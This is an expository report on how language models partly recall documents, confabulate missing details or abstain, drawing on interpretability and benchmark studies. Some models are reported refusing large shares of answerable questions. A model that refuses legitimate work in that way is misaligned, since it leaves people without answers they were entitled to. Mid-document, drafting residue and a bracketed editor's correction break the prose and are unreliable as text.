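# Partial recall and confabulation in language models: finding out what a model knows of a document

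## What a model can keep of a document

A language model has partial recall of a document when it can produce some of the document's content or wording but not the rest. Large language models, the software behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers train a model by running a huge amount of text through a neural network and adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. The finished model contains the adjusted weights and no copy of the documents, and for most documents the weights hold only part of the text.

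Partial recall is hard to detect from a model's answers. A model will often answer that it does not know a text that was absent from its training data. But it may give five correct details about a text it half knows and a sixth with no basis, all in the same confident tone. The sixth detail is a confabulation, a word that researchers use in several incompatible ways.

Suppose a public body has put a charter on its website, with a preamble, a few headed chapters and 40 points that a reader could check against the text, such as how many days' notice a meeting needs, which panel hears appeals and exactly what the body promises the public. Newspapers often quoted one sentence of the preamble, and a law blog summarised the chapter on appeals. The notice period, 21 days, appears only in the charter itself. A model trained on all of these pages and asked about the charter without a copy will get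 some of the 40 points right.

### The weights and the prompt

A model can answer a question about the charter using its prompt, its weights, or both. The prompt is everything the model is given when it answers, including the question, earlier messages, a pasted copy of the charter, or a page that a search tool fetched. Parametric knowledge is what the model can produce from its trained weights without having the text in its prompt.

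The distinction between knowledge stored in a model's weights and knowledge retrieved as text was already standard when Mallen and colleagues (2022) measured what each contributes in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They wrote PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works that vary widely in fame, and tested ten models on it with and without a retrieved Wikipedia passage. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a passage beat GPT-3 davinci-003, a far larger model, without one. On popular subjects, however, the passage sometimes misled large models that would have answered correctly without it.

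*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) starts from the observation that models generalise flexibly from text in the prompt but often fail to do the same with knowledge in their weights. A model with the charter in its prompt can reverse a clause and combine it with another, but a model with only a trace of the charter in its weights may only be able to complete the clause. Good answers from an assistant with a search tool switched on are therefore very little evidence of its parametric knowledge.

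### What survives training

Several kinds of content can survive, and a model may have any of them without the others:

- Exact wording. Verbatim recall reproduces a passage word for word, and near-verbatim recall does so with a few small changes.
- Gist, the meaning of a passage without its wording. A model with gist recall of the appeals chapter can explain that there are two stages of appeal and cannot quote a line of it.
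- Structure: the headings, their order, the number of chapters.
- Single details, such as a date, a name or a sum, sometimes cut off from the passage they belonged to.
- Second-hand knowledge, which reached the model through reviews, quotations and summaries and would be there even if the document itself had never entered the training data.

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that a model can keep a document's wording and its content to different degrees. The researchers chose 36 documents that appeared after the training cutoff of OLMo-2, an open family of models. The documents were computer science papers, American appellate opinions and medical case reports. Other models rewrote each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer exchange. The researchers then trained OLMo-2 further on either the originals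 or the rewrites, with the same number of relevant tokens in each condition.

In the version of the experiment closest to ordinary training, a 7-billion-parameter model initially answered 34.3% of multiple-choice questions about the originals' facts correctly. Training on the originals raised this to 37.2%, while training on the rewrites alone raised it to 42.3%. The originals helped more on a second test, which asked the model to finish sentences that closely followed them. The average log-probability of the right words (closer to zero is better) rose from −16.30 to −10.00 with the originals and to −11.99 with the rewrites. The model trained on the rewrites never saw the originals, yet it learned more of their content, though less of their wording, than the model trained on them. The gains in accuracy are modest, and a small web of machine-written rewrites is cleaner than real commentary.

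So a good answer about appeals in the charter may come entirely from the law blog, and it would then share the blog's omissions and mistakes.

The claim that a model keeps a document's structure rests more on inference. Headings recur in tables of contents, menus and links, so they are probably repeated more often than the paragraphs beneath them. If so, a model could list the charter's chapters correctly but recall almost nothing of their contents.

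### Exposure

The best-documented reason for patchy recall is that some passages appear in the training data far more often than others. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. They compared these counts with the accuracy of models whose training data is public. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on trivia questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on those with 10,000.

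Kandpal and colleagues' count of relevant documents is crude. When they read a sample of 300 matched documents, a third contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant to it. Rare questions might also be harder for other reasons, so they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, so the number of relevant documents probably does affect accuracy.

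Mallen and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for a model's exposure to a subject, and found that larger models were only slightly better at answering questions about rarely viewed subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a 20-billion-parameter model scored 16% and davinci-003 scored 19%.

Those models are now old, and the scores have moved a long way since. The slope has not gone away. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated checker compared every title, author, year and venue with bibliographic databases, and the researchers combined accuracy and relevance into a quality score between 0 and 1. For 16 models of known size the scores roughly follow

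quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fitted α is about 1.48 and β about 0.46. By arithmetic, a model ten times larger gains as much as a topic would from a literature some 1,600 times larger. Size and literature together account for 60% of the variance.

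The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Citation counts show a similar pattern. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model recalled more of the less-cited papers.

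This evidence is correlational. The number of works on a topic is a proxy for its share of the training data, which only the developers can inspect for most of these models. One of the researchers co-founded the service that did the checking, but the other four ran its validation. In that validation, the service agreed with human raters 94.4% of the time.

Smith and colleagues suggest that a network holds far more facts than it has independent dimensions, so the facts overlap, which is called superposition, and reading out one fact brings in some interference from the others. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, a larger network has less interference, and the network can recall the fact when the signal exceeds the interference. They offer this mechanism as motivation for the curve and do not claim to have derived the curve from it, but it fits how recall decays. The 405-billion-parameter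 Llama gave 72% fully correct references and 13% that the checker could not confirm, while the 8-billion version gave 30% and 42%. The remaining references showed partial recall within a single line, citing real papers with a wrong year, venue or co-author.

Earlier work by Chang and colleagues, which *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises, injected fictional facts during training and found that knowledge built up through many small updates, which faded unless the fact appeared again. *LMEnt* (2025) followed facts through a training run and found that frequency alone did not determine which ones the model learned or forgot. The point in training at which a fact first appeared may matter as well. A model could therefore keep one clause of the charter and forget another that is equally common.

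### Variety of phrasing

Repeating a sentence a thousand times is a poor way to teach a model its content. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies, and rewording the biographies raised recall of the facts from 9.7% to 96.6%, according to the figures Lee and colleagues cite. In their own experiments, Lee and colleagues found that paraphrasing helped only at smaller batch sizes (the amount of text used for each weight update), so the size of the effect depends on the training setup. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that a model trained on one repeated sentence fell well short on questions that required using the fact, often giving answers that were only approximately right. Restatements, question-and-answer pairs and worked implications cut the gap to 3–4 points.

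To examine why variety matters so much when the fact is the same, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the fact from the form of the request. They taught the capitals of fictional countries to two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M. One copy saw these facts only as statements, and the other saw them in five forms, including questions and dialogue. Both copies then received identical training on new capitals, all as plain statements.

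Afterwards, both copies could complete "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. When the request was written as a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the five-form copy gave the right answer for 97.7% of the new facts and the statement-only copy for 0.0%. Four times as much training on the statements did not improve the statement-only copy's result. Rewriting the request to end in "is" raised its accuracy to 94.8%, so the facts were already in its weights. Training on varied forms had taught the five-form copy to retrieve facts, including ones it met later. This skill was limited, since even the five-form copy reached only 16.5% when asked with "X's capital is".

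These results come from small models and artificial facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap in large models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In that paper, a fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, and as known only if the model also answers four questions about it, in two phrasings and two directions. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. When allowed to reason, they recalled a good part of what they had missed.

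This changes how one should read the older results on rare facts, because rarity reduced retrieval more than encoding in Gemini-3-Pro. The model had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of those from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited.

I would not stretch the 95% to the charter, or to most documents. -> must avoid "I". 

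The 95% does not extend to documents in general, since Wikipedia is text that developers have every reason to include... 

[Correction: the two fragments just above, from "I would not stretch" to "every reason to include...", are drafting residue and should be deleted. The section continues here.]

The 95% figure does not apply to documents in general. Developers have good reason to include Wikipedia in training, and many other sites copy and reword it, while the charter has one home page and a blog post. That difference may also explain why Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing where Jang and colleagues found a very large one. The Wikipedia facts had probably already reached the large models in many forms.

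### Direction

The order in which a text states the parts of a fact also affects whether a model can recall it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on sentences about fictitious people, such as one naming Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. When the training sentences put the description first, the model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When they put the name first and the model was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

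The same researchers found a milder version of the curse with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which order the training data favoured, and the model's training may have discouraged answers about private individuals. Models easily reversed a statement when it was in the prompt, so the curse applies to facts stored in the weights.

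Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because word and fact frequencies follow Zipf's law. A few items are very common and most are rare, so many facts appear in only one order. They propose training on reversed text as well. Another remedy is to hide words and train the model to restore them. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined models that could answer reverse questions after this training, and found that a fact and its reverse still looked like two separate entries inside the models. Their analysis could detect only linear links between the two, so a nonlinear link remains possible.

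The reversal curse is smaller in current models, and it seems to be more a difficulty in producing the answer than in recognizing it. Calderon and colleagues report that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. On multiple-choice questions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. These results may partly reflect facts that the web states in both orders, unlike the facts about Berglund's fictitious people.

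If a charter reads "The Review Panel hears appeals", a model may be able to say what the Review Panel does but unable to name the body that hears appeals, though it can still pick the panel from a list.

### Confabulation and abstention

Confabulation is a medical term for statements, typically by patients with brain damage, that do not fit the patient's history or present situation. The false account fills a gap in memory, and the patient does not intend to deceive. Writers on language models borrowed the term as a narrower alternative to "hallucination", which covers almost any false or unsupported output, and then narrowed its meaning further in different ways.

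*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model given identical instructions sometimes answers a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly and sometimes incorrectly. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* still uses the term in this way, describing confabulated answers as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent across samples.

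Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, start from the clinical idea of missing or inaccessible memory but define confabulation differently, as a confident error that no equivalent rewording, instruction or sampling setting corrects. If some variant does bring out the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. Farquhar and colleagues use the sotorasib answer as an example of confabulation, but under Kim and colleagues' definition it would generally be a semantic illusion. Smith and colleagues use the word more loosely than either group, for factual recall errors in general.

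This report uses "confabulation" to mean a false or ungrounded detail that a model gives in place of a missing one, without expressing doubt. A detail is "missing" if the model can't produce it on that occasion, even though it may well be stored in the weights. "Ungrounded" includes lucky guesses, which are true but not based on anything the model retained. The charter's 21-day notice period illustrates these distinctions.

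| Answers about the notice period | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Working definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days", however one asks | Not a confabulation, since the error is stable | Confabulation | Confabulation, unless a faulty source taught the model "30" |
| 14, 30 or 60 days on different attempts, never 21 | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| 30 days at first, 21 on some other attempts | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | The wrong answers are confabulations |
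| "I am not sure, perhaps 30 days", never 21 | Definition does not turn on stated doubt | Expressed uncertainty | Hedged guess, not a confabulation |

Abstention is declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Kim and colleagues place it within a wider class, expressed uncertainty, which also includes low-confidence answers like the one in the last row. Distinguishing abstention from low-confidence answers is useful because a model that abstains on the notice period gives the reader no number, while a hedged guess gives one with a warning that it may be wrong.

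## How a model settles between answering and saying it does not know

Developers have to train a model to abstain. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, will follow almost any question with something that looks like an answer, because answers usually follow questions in its training data. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on questions about non-existent things and questions with false premises. The base version of Llama 2 7B refused 7.4% of these and 7.1% of ordinary questions, so it hardly distinguished between the two. The chat version, which Meta had trained further on human feedback, refused 25.5% and 10.1%. GPT-4 did best, at 65.1% and 12.1%. These rates are old, but the gap between the base and chat versions suggests that abstention comes largely from the later training.

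### Refusal by default

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how this works in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as a mention of sport or a first name. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced the first word of a reply.

Their main example is a name that Haiku does not recognise. Given the bare words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". Asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The researchers' account of the chat reply, and of why a famous name gets a different one, goes as follows:

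1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Features that respond to any exchange between a human and an assistant feed this group directly, so it is active by default, whatever the question.
2. A personal name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. The word "sport" activates other features that push the model towards naming a sport. With Michael Batkin this push is the weaker one, and the model apologises.
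4. With Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the features behind the apology. The model answers "Basketball".

The activity in the last step is a known-entity signal, which marks a name or title as familiar. To test whether it controls the outcome, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features while Haiku processed the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes began its answer with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

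Switching on the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions that did work required pushing features well above the levels they normally reach, and the researchers took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The researchers' example of a real error matters most for partial recall. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name one. The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson, but several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed the features active for Karpathy far enough, the "can't answer" features became active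 again and Haiku eventually refused to name a paper.

Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, which was enough to suppress the refusal even though it could not produce a correct title. Once it had started to answer, it substituted a paper associated with his field. The researchers traced only this natural error in detail, and they published only cases where their method worked. The intervention is still good evidence that familiarity caused this particular answer.

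This problem may be worse for documents than for people. The imaginary charter has one title and 40 checkable points. If the title prompts a model to answer, as Karpathy's name did, then a model that knows the charter only from newspaper quotations will try to answer questions about all 40 points, including the notice period, which no newspaper mentioned.

### How researchers found the signal in other models

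Anthropic's researchers built on work with open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for features that respond to known or unknown names in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked each model for facts about them, such as a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

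They decomposed the models' activity with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each feature they measured how often it was active on the last token of a known name and on the last token of an unknown one. The difference between the two frequencies gives a separation score:

s(known) = f(known) − f(unknown)

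The score for unknown names reverses the subtraction. The researchers excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. They then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, which ruled out features that only recognised, say, film titles. The best features were in the middle layers of the network.

In Gemma 2 2B, a small change to a famous name was enough to activate the chosen "unknown" feature. It responded to "Michael Joordan", to a film called "20 Angry Men" and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, features for unknown names were active more often and features for known names less often, as the researchers had predicted.

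They then steered the model, which means adding a feature's direction to its internal activity as it runs:

x(new) = x + αd

where x is the activity at one point in the network, d the direction of the feature, and α the strength of the push. Across 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Removing the model's ability to write in that direction sharply reduced refusals. Pushing along the "known" direction reduced them only slightly, but it could produce a confabulation. Asked when Wilson Brown, an invented player, was born, the unmodified model replied that it had no access to such information. The steered model called him a professional baseball player and gave his birth date as August 1, 1994. Steering with the "unknown" feature also made the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born. The effects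 were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

Ferrando and colleagues used dictionaries trained on the base model, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat version. A base model therefore distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and later training seems to connect this distinction to refusing. The features also affected recall. Some attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) carry facts about an entity from its name to the point where the answer begins, and these heads attended less to the name when the "unknown" feature was active. The signal may therefore influence both whether the model attempts an answer and how much it retrieves.

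The models used the signal poorly when asked about it directly. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities, and steering changed this only a little.

Discarding the intermediate entities made the features easier to find, but those entities are the cases most like the charter. The experiments show that these models separate clearly known names from clearly unknown ones, but not how the signal behaves for something half known. The best direct evidence on that is still the single case of Karpathy.

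### Does every model refuse by default?

Work from 2026 supports the idea of competing pushes towards answering and abstaining, but gives less support to the idea that abstaining is generally the default.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families. Just before the first word of a reply, they compared the model's score for its most favoured opening of an answer with its score for the most favoured opening of an abstention:

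Δ = z(answer) − z(abstention)

If Δ is zero or more, the model prefers to answer. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. AUROC is the chance that a random answerable question has a higher Δ than a random unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the models still preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

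The researchers traced Δ to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Some of these built up a preference for answering in earlier layers. Others promoted abstention in later layers but were often too weak to reverse that preference. Amplifying the first group tenfold removed nearly all unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the second group a thousandfold hardly reduced unsupported answers.

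In this account, answering comes first and abstention is a late correction, roughly the reverse of what happens in Haiku. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no settled answer and questions about a supplied text that didn't contain the information needed. Recognizing a name does little to help a model detect either problem.

For *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) wrote 784 factual questions, including 153 about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Of the 296 questions about events before its training cutoff, Qwen3-1.7B got 156 wrong and refused none. On questions about later events, nearly all of which mention a year, it refused 147 times and gave 246 wrong answers. A date in the question seems to have led this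 model to abstain far more than a lack of knowledge did.

Kazei also trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to predict whether the model was about to refuse or confabulate. A probe might rely only on the question's topic or date, so he compared it with classifiers that saw only the question and its category. The probe beat the best of these by 16.3 percentage points on Gemma 2 2B and by 7.4 on Qwen3-1.7B. On Llama 3.2 3B the gain was 2.2 points, within the noise. The Gemma result supports Ferrando and colleagues' finding that this model contains information about whether it will refuse before it starts writing.

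Pushing Qwen's activations along a refusal direction made it begin a refusal every time, but only about a third of these replies ended as real refusals. In the rest, the model went back to answering. Forcing it to start with the usual opening words of a refusal produced the same proportion of real refusals. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into confabulations and left correct answers correct. So the direction controlled how a reply began but had little effect on the facts available to the model.

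Kazei found no distinct feature for confabulation in Qwen. Confabulation looked like an ordinary attempt to answer without the fact, which suggests that this model tries to answer by default. This is one researcher's study of very small models, and Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, though a stronger system with web search largely agreed with the grades. More than half of the reference answers were unverified. An error in one of them could cause a right answer to be graded as wrong, but could not affect whether a response counted as a refusal.

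The difference between Haiku and Qwen probably comes from training. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that, when asked about people of varying renown, some models often refused if the person was little known, while others never refused and always wrote a confident biography. Default refusal is well supported for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but because models differ, each of the others needs its own test.

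### Questions about things that do not exist

If a known-entity signal is what overrides abstention, models should abstain reliably when they know nothing about an entity. Invented names can test this, because a model has nothing to recall about them and must make up any specific detail it gives.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, ran this test on 13 models from 2024, using two sets of made-up names. For the first, they recombined words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked a database to confirm that each name was new. This gave them 8,000 questions about things such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. For the second, they had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and discarded any name that a web search found. Another model judged whether each reply treated the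 thing as real, and agreed with human judges in about 95% of cases.

The table shows the share of invented things that each model described as real. The last column, from a separate part of the benchmark, shows the share of answerable questions drawn from Wikipedia that the model declined to answer.

| Results from Bang and colleagues | Recombined species and medicines | Invented businesses, events and products | Answerable questions refused |
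|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

The middle column seems to be fairly good evidence that models recognise complete ignorance, at least outside the Mistral family, but the other two columns make that claim look much weaker. Every model did worse on the recombined names, most of them by a wide margin. The two Llama 3.1 models in the table succeeded partly because they refused most questions of any kind. Claude 3 Sonnet often refused the wrong questions. It refused more than half of the answerable ones but still described most of the invented species and medicines.

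In *PHANTOMBENCH* (June 2026), Jung and Gonen built a larger test with 62,411 invented terms and names. They spliced words from real terms to make terms such as "entermolecule chemistry", and joined common patterns to specific words to make names such as "Battle for Wagner". They kept only those that never appeared in a public corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. They then asked models whether each one existed, what it meant, and when and where it arose, and counted a reply as a hallucination unless the model abstained.

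On the full set, Llama 3.1 8B failed to abstain on 7.3% of questions and Gemma 3 12B on 73.3%. Newer and larger models were not consistently better. On a sample of about a thousand invented names of events, works and places, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain on 29% to 36% of questions, depending on what was asked. Within the Qwen 3 family, the failure rate on questions about place fell from 33% for the 1.7 billion parameter model to 16% at 14 billion, then rose to 43% at 32 billion.

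Some models' answers depended heavily on the form of the question. With its reasoning set to low, GPT-OSS 20B wrongly accepted only 4.7% of invented names when asked whether they existed, but gave a substantive reply 80.4% of the time when asked where they were or where they took place. The model could evidently reject most of these names, but it rarely did so when the question assumed they existed. More reasoning lowered the rate of substantive replies about place to 67.5%.

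### Why a plausible invention still gets an answer

An invented name usually consists of familiar parts, and a model can draw an answer from them. Bang and colleagues quote a Claude model describing *Koponeniella brandegeei*, an invented plant, as a flowering plant native to Mexico. Real Mexican plants have *brandegeei* in their names, including a cactus from Baja California, and the detail about Mexico probably came from them. Familiar parts would also explain why every model did worse on recombined names than on invented businesses. However, the two sets also differ in subject, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

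Models also fabricate answers in programming. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models coding requests they could not fulfil, some involving plausible but non-existent software. In 18% of the fabricated replies about such software, the model wrote ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it. Because the code was real, checking it against a register of real packages would not have revealed the problem.

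Whether a model answers or says it does not know also depends on the kind of relation a question asks about. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models with questions about invented subjects, covering 15 kinds of relation, such as which constellation an object belongs to. It measured how nearly "linear" each relation was, meaning how well one simple formula could turn the model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. The more linear the relation, the more often the models invented an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. One possible explanation is that a simple formula gives a result for any subject, so a model can produce a constellation for the invented object "Bolo-03459" as easily as for a real star.

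A model may have no memory of a name because the thing is rare rather than invented, and no model can entirely avoid this ambiguity. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented concepts, rare real ones and common ones, across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. Abstention rates for invented concepts correlated strongly with those for rare ones (0.755) and weakly with those for common ones (0.322). A model that refuses every faintly familiar name will also refuse real but obscure things, while one that tries to help with obscure things will sometimes describe invented ones as if they were real. Evaluations that reward guessing push developers towards the second kind of model.

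The claim that models abstain when they know nothing therefore holds best for chat models asked directly whether something exists, or about a name whose parts suggest little. It becomes unreliable when the name resembles real ones and the question assumes that the thing exists. A question about the appeals chapter of an invented charter meets both conditions. It assumes that the charter exists, and the charter's title resembles real ones because the titles of official documents consist mostly of common words in a common order.

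Three details of the tests limit what the failure rates show. Jung and Gonen count any information about an invented term as a hallucination, but a reader could reasonably work out a meaning for "levamisole dermatitis", one of their examples, from its two real words. They also found that web search often helps commercial assistants abstain, so the rates are a better measure of parametric knowledge than of products with search. The newest models they tested, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-OSS 20B, date from 2025, and later models may do better.

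An abstention can also contain errors. When Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely, they found false or invented claims about related concepts in 17.2% of them. A model may correctly reply that it has no record of a charter and then describe a second charter that doesn't exist either.

### The feeling of knowing in people

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in human memory. People who cannot recall a word are often sure that they know it and would recognise it if they saw it. In his 1993 accessibility model, Asher Koriat argued that this feeling of knowing depends on whatever comes to mind during the search, such as a first letter or a related word. He rejected the explanation that the mind can directly detect a stored memory it cannot recall. In his account, the feeling grows stronger as people retrieve more information and as it comes more easily, whether the information is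 right or wrong.

In Koriat's experiments, people memorised short strings of letters and later recalled as many as they could. They then rated how likely they were to recognise the full string. Their ratings rose with the number of letters they produced, whether or not the letters were correct. The ratings were still a useful guide, because most of the letters people produced were correct.

Similarly, a model with partial recall of the charter can produce the famous sentence from the preamble and the gist of the appeals chapter. This may make it more likely to answer a question about the notice period, even though neither is relevant. The question about Karpathy's paper fits the same pattern, since the model had plenty of information about him and lacked only the answer.

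But the signal that Ferrando and colleagues measured is closer to a different theory of human memory, in which the feeling of knowing depends on how familiar the words of the question are. They measured it on the last token of a name, before the model had produced any fact, whereas Koriat collected his ratings after people had tried to recall the answer. Testing Koriat's theory on a language model would require varying how many details, right or wrong, the model can retrieve about equally familiar names, and checking whether its readiness to answer rises with the number.

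The human feeling is also an experience that people can report and use to decide whether to keep searching. These experiments don't show that a model has such an experience. Gemma 2 2B clearly distinguished known from unknown names internally, but still leaned towards "Yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name.

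## How the gaps in a half-known text are filled

A known-entity signal can lead a model to answer, but it does not supply the missing detail. The model then fills the gap, usually with something of the right type, such as a number of days for a notice period or a person's name for an author. Some of these inventions draw on what the model has retained about the subject, while others would be much the same for any subject.

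### Errors that depend on the subject

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, illustrate the difference with two wrong birthplaces. Barack Obama's name often appears near Chicago in training text. This association helps a model answer some questions about his life, but it can also lead the model to say he was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu. The researchers call this an associated hallucination. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". This is an unassociated hallucination, because nothing the model has learned connects her to Portland. Both are confabulations under the working definition.

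The experiment itself did not use birthplaces. The researchers built 12,293 unfinished sentences from Wikidata, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete them. They then sorted the wrong answers as follows:

1. The model completes the sentence normally, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each possible next token.
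2. They run the sentence again with attention from the person's name blocked, so that later positions in the text cannot draw on it.
3. They measure how far the probabilities have moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ.
4. A wrong answer counts as associated if the shift is larger than the average shift for correct answers, and as unassociated if it is not.

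If hiding the name barely changes the probabilities, the model would have given a similar answer about almost anyone.

The cut-off is strict because it is the average for correct answers, and some correct answers must fall below it. The unassociated group therefore probably includes errors that depend on the name about as much as some correct answers do, so the count of associated hallucinations is probably too low.

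| Llama 3 8B | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Share of answers about the least popular people | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers about the most popular people | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| AUROC of five detectors in telling the error from a correct answer | – | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refusals after training to refuse unassociated hallucinations | 29.5% | 28% | 82% |

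Mistral 7B gave similar counts, with 1,284 associated and 7,655 unassociated hallucinations.

Three of the five detectors were probes trained on the model's internal states. The other two used the answer's probability and the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page. All five separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers well. On associated hallucinations, the best probe reached only 0.69, and probability and page views did no better than chance.

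The refusal figures in the table show the same problem. The researchers trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but it refused those that had led to associated hallucinations no more often than those it had answered correctly. When the researchers trained it to refuse questions that had led to associated hallucinations instead, Llama refused only 33% of new questions of that type.

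The sorting used attention to the name, so associated hallucinations would be expected to depend on that attention. The researchers therefore also corrupted the model's representation of the name and the model's internal state at the last token, neither of which they had used for sorting. Both changes affected associated hallucinations about as much as correct answers, and affected unassociated hallucinations much less.

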